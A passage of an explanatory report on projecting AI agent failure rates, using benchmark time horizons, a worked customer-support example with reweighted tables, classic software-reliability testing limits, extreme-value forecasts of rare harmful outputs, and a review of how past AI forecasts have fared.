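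### Can both kinds of evidence be right?

A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. At METR's current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be a year and a half behind the benchmarks. If that lag were constant, a forecaster could correct for it by making every predicted date a year and a half later. The correction fails if the lag is growing, as Naam believes.

Part of the lag may come from how METR and OpenAI count hours. METR times newcomers to a task, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to a researcher who already knows the code. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own repairs, a task that OpenAI lists at 16 minutes would take them between 80 minutes and almost five hours. If 20% of requests were also impossible, the 80% horizon in METR's hours would be between 3.5 and 13 hours. That range includes the six to nine hours that Naam derived from the index,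 so different definitions could account for the whole gap.

They could also account for much less. The figures of 5 and 18 come from a handful of repairs at one organization, and the 20% is an assumption. Other errors may make the gap look smaller than it is, for example if OpenAI's classifier accepts code that a reviewer would reject.

OpenAI could resolve much of this by having newcomers complete a sample of the delegated tasks, which would show how its hours compare with METR's. It could also test the models researchers used in October on the tasks they delegated in March. If the models again succeeded on about 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the change in models would explain nearly all of the rise since March. If they succeeded on about 30%, most of the rise would have come from the change in what researchers delegated.

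## How to project a failure rate for a particular use

An organization that plans to give one job to an AI system needs to know the failure rate on its own cases, for today's model and the next few, rather than how far benchmarks lag behind real work in general. It can measure today's rate directly and extrapolate from it, as long as it treats different kinds of case separately.

Suppose a company's support desk uses an AI agent to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. This example and its numbers are invented, but the steps would be much the same for a law firm or a hospital.

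### Define failure and the deployment mix

The company should first define failure by things that staff can check later, such as wrong information, a refund of the wrong amount, or a case that an employee had to reopen within 30 days. It also needs a rule for cases that the agent hands off to a person. It is better to report these separately, because if they count as successes, an agent that hands off every hard case will look almost perfect. Serious failures, such as giving a customer's address to a stranger, also need their own count because they are too rare to affect the total much.

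The company then estimates the deployment mix by sorting a random sample of recent cases. It might find that 70% are routine questions, 25% take several steps, and 5% are exceptional, such as a disputed charge on a closed account. With a sample of 1,000 cases, the true share of exceptional cases could be from about 4% to 6.5%. The sample should come from all the cases the agent will receive, not only those that staff picked for a trial. The mix may change after launch, for example if instant answers encourage customers to ask simple questions more often.

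### Run the same tasks on every model

To see a trend, the company needs anchor tasks, which it keeps unchanged and runs on each new model. It can make them from old cases, with a frozen copy of the order database and the refund rules that applied at the time, and keep them private. The grader should stay the same too, although people still have to check a sample of its grades for each generation of models.

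Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale. After the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, closed in March 2025, they ran its six benchmarks on more than 2,000 models released up to March 2026, using the same testing procedure. They also found that testing a carefully chosen subset of models gave almost the same curves for about a fifth of the cost.

Without anchor tasks, even checking an old forecast can be hard. *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the AI-2027 scenario's forecast for OSWorld, a test of computer use, with scores on OSWorld-Verified, the test's successor. The post argues that the two tests are interchangeable, but the best evidence would be scores for the same models on both.

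If the company improves its scaffold every year, it could also mistake its own engineering for progress in the models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of about 33% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold using a model of that name scored 62.2%. The company can avoid this mistake by running each model twice, once with a fixed scaffold to measure the trend and once with the current scaffold to measure the failure rate its customers will see.

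### Reweight to the deployment mix

The company now has a failure rate for each kind of case and multiplies it by that kind's share of the work:

| Kind of case | Share | Last year's failure rate | Part of total | This year's failure rate | Part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 2% | 1.40 | 1% | 0.70 |
| Multi-step | 25% | 10% | 2.50 | 5% | 1.25 |
| Exceptional | 5% | 40% | 2.00 | 36% | 1.80 |
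| Total | | | **5.90%** | | **3.75%** |

Failures on routine and multi-step cases halved, but the total fell by only 36%. Exceptional cases make up 5% of the desk's cases and now account for 48% of its failures.

A benchmark could easily leave these cases out, since they are hard to specify and grade. If it included only routine and multi-step cases, in the same proportions as at the desk, the measured failure rate would fall from 4.1% to 2.05%. The company would expect 205 failures in 10,000 cases but get 375. It would also think failures were halving every year.

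With reweighting, the test doesn't have to match the mix. A test of 1,000 cases that matched the mix would include only 50 exceptional ones. A test of the same size with equal numbers of each kind would include 333 and would estimate last year's overall rate just as precisely, to within about 1.4 percentage points.

Even 333 exceptional cases per model would be too few to confirm the improvement from 40% to 36% if each model attempted different cases, because the margin of error on the change would be about 7 points. Giving both models the same 333 cases as anchor tasks would shrink the margin to about 3.4 points if only 10% of the outcomes changed.

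### Extrapolate each kind separately

The table below extends the desk's trend by two years in four ways. The first three assume that failure rates keep falling by the same percentage each year. The fourth assumes that the model will always fail at least 0.5% of routine cases and 2% of multi-step ones, and that its failure rate on exceptional cases stops falling.

| What the company extrapolates | This year | Next year | Year after |
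|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark without exceptional cases | 2.05% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| The overall failure rate | 3.75% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Each kind separately | 3.75% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Each kind, with floors | 3.75% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

Extrapolating the overall failure rate gives a projection that is too optimistic, even though the starting rate is correct. As the failures that are easy to eliminate disappear, those that decline slowly make up a growing share of the rest, so the overall rate falls more slowly each year.

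Two models' results aren't enough to estimate a floor, so the company has to try several values. Reading the failures helps, because those caused by a broken test or a wrong verdict don't belong in the forecast. The company should also vary the mix of cases. If, in two years, exceptional cases make up 3% of the work and there are no floors, the failure rate will be 1.4%. If they make up 8% and the pessimistic assumptions hold, it will be 3.8%. A reasonable forecast is therefore 140 to 380 failures in 10,000 cases, before allowing for sampling error.

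The required level of reliability can matter as much as the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

### Test the method on later models

Before trusting its forecast, the company should check whether the same method would have worked in the past. It can fit the trend to older models, predict the scores of newer ones, and compare those predictions with the actual scores.

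Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods in this way. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first from all the groups before it. Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly from the release date or the computing power used in training. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either a summary of other benchmark scores or an Elo rating based on which answers people prefer. The typical error ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. For their real forecasts, they chose the method that uses the release date to predict an Elo rating and the Elo rating to predict a benchmark score. Its error was 9.5 points.

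An error of 9.5 points is tolerable for a model that scores 50%, but it would make a forecast of 3.75% failures worthless. The support desk should therefore measure its forecast errors as ratios, separately for each kind of case, and test the method over a period as long as the forecast. Some of Pimpale and colleagues' test periods lasted only two months, and they acknowledge that these provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

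Comparing the method with a simple baseline shows how much it adds. Zhang and colleagues' curves missed their 98% target by 2.2 percentage points on average. A flat line that ignored computing power missed it by 3.6 points. For the support desk, the natural baseline is the assumption that next year's model will fail as often as this year's.

### How low a failure rate can testing show?

If the agent has a failure rate of $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

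$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. At five minutes per case, checking 3,000 results by hand would take 250 hours. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05% is better than the 0.1% target but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

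The trials have to be independent and match the deployment mix, so running 300 cases ten times each does not count as 3,000 trials. The grader also has to catch the failures. If it catches 80% of them, 3,000 apparent passes show only that the failure rate is below 0.125%, and if it catches 20%, the upper limit rises to 0.5%.

Engineers have already reached the limits of this approach with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Observing a single failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

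A program's failure rate can fall steadily and still take too long to reach its target. Butler and Finelli describe a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six bug fixes. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes to reach its target failure rate, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the majority output is used. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

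The support desk would face the same problem if it used a second AI model to check the first. If the checker misses 10% of failures of every kind, the failure rate drops from 3.75% to about 0.4%. If it misses 60% of the failures on exceptional cases, because those cases are hard for both models, the rate drops only to 1.3%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing, after running for $t_0$ without failing, is

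$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the chance is one half, so an agent that has handled 3,000 cases perfectly has only about an even chance of handling the next 3,000 perfectly. Prior evidence would improve the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it has to be very strong. Someone who needs a median of a million hours between failures, but can test for only a thousand, must believe before testing starts that the system meets that requirement.

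Trials of an old version are also weaker evidence about a new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that only long use without failures can rule this out. Replacing the model is a much larger change than fixing a bug, so the company would have to repeat its 3,000 trials for each new model.

Some readers took the 1993 paper to mean that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate below about one in 10,000 or 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By then, faster computers had made very long tests practical, so whether the test software and the grader could be trusted became a larger source of doubt. Testing AI agents raises a similar problem, because running 30,000 trials is often much easier than grading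 them correctly.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A company may want to know about failures it has never seen, such as an agent revealing a customer's address. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a test with no failures. A language model's answers vary, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one if asked 10,000 times. The paper calls the chance that a query produces the harmful behavior its elicitation probability. Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

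Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi$ and assumes that, for the riskiest queries, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

In the second equation, $\psi$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of $n$.

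For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in $10^6$, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in $10^4$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably not have shown it.

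Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings for this test. The average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

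Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to calculate. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for telltale words. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would elicit a harmful answer more than half the time.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The researchers also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 queries.

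All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model or customers found new uses for it. The line is based on ten data points, and the researchers checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They think it would extend further, but nobody has shown this for the billions of queries that popular models receive. The method extrapolates only to more queries of the same model, so the company would have to repeat the measurements for each new model.

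Measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the compute needed by steering the model to give harmful answers more often, then correcting the estimate for the steering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate elicitation probabilities and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

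### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have published few predictions of failure rates in real use, but several of their benchmark forecasts can now be checked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey in which 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the predictions in the group's own scenario. The table shows the scores as failure rates and includes Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for agents with the best available scaffolds.

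| Forecast | Benchmark | Predicted failure rate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 13% | 19% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 34% | 18% |
| Survey median, end of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 12% | 19% |
| Survey median, end of 2025 | Cybench | 38% | 18% |
| Survey median, end of 2025 | OSWorld | 40% | 27% |
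| Survey median, end of 2025 | FrontierMath | 60% | 59% |
| AI 2027, mid-2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 15% | 25.5% |

These are good forecasts of success rates, but as forecasts of failure rates, several were wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2 within about a year. The errors went in both directions, so no single correction would have fixed them. If the support desk's forecast for next year is 2.6%, an error of up to a factor of 2 would put the true rate anywhere from 1.3% to 5.2%, which is wider than the range from its own assumptions.

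All three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too optimistic. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the reason, because it estimated that only 5–10% of questions were faulty and models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks. But OpenAI's later audit suggested that models that hadn't memorized any answers could score at most about 84%, and all three forecasts were above that. Allowing for an error floor caused by the test itself would have made the forecasts more accurate.

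Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models. The forecasts were too low for both Cybench and RE-Bench. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, they predicted 0.73 by January 2026 and 1 around December 2026, but the best score at the end of 2025 was already 1.13. However, that score covers only five of the seven tasks, and the Cybench result covers 39 of 40.

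The AI Futures Project estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in AI 2027. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 0.66 times as fast as the line on the project's published graph, but that graph contained an error. The same progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario.

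The AI Futures Project has since shortened its timelines. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, over three months, one forecaster's median date for AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than the AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's switch to a new task suite was one reason, so part of the change may come from the new tasks rather than faster progress.

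Ajeya Cotra's forecasts were wrong in different directions in different years. Cotra overestimated almost every benchmark score for 2025 but still finished third in the survey. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours because of Claude Opus 4.6. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. METR's November figure of roughly 40 hours is well above the first forecast but well below the second. The year isn't over, and METR has changed its tasks since, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months. The original 80th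 percentile has so far been the most accurate, which is a good reason to publish a range.

These few results can't show which method forecasts best. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, which is whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. They also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so a benchmark may saturate before a longer forecast can be checked against it.

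### What each method can project

The limits in this table assume correct grading and uncontaminated tasks. Where a method has been tested on past data, the third column is based on those results.

| Method | What it can project | How far ahead | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct trials on the deployment mix | The current system's failure rate, down to about 3/n | Until the model, tools or mix changes | Too few trials, related failures, missed failures |
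| Anchor tasks for each kind, reweighted | Future models' failure rate in one particular use | One or two generations, if the method worked on earlier ones | A new mix, unknown floors, too few rare cases |
| Time horizons | Success rates between about 50% and 80% on tasks like METR's | About a year, for task lengths already tested | New kinds of task, too few long tasks, use at 99% |
| Capability indices | Scores on benchmarks of known difficulty | About a year | Few links between tests, uneven skills |
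| Repeated runs | How consistently the current model gets the same result | No established trend yet | Runs that share a cause of failure |
| Extreme values | One model's rare behaviors across more queries | Up to 1,000 times the number of test queries, but not to new models | New kinds of query, attackers who adapt |
| Records of real work | Failure rates on the tasks people currently delegate | A few months, if delegation stays stable | People delegating different tasks, uncertain outcomes |
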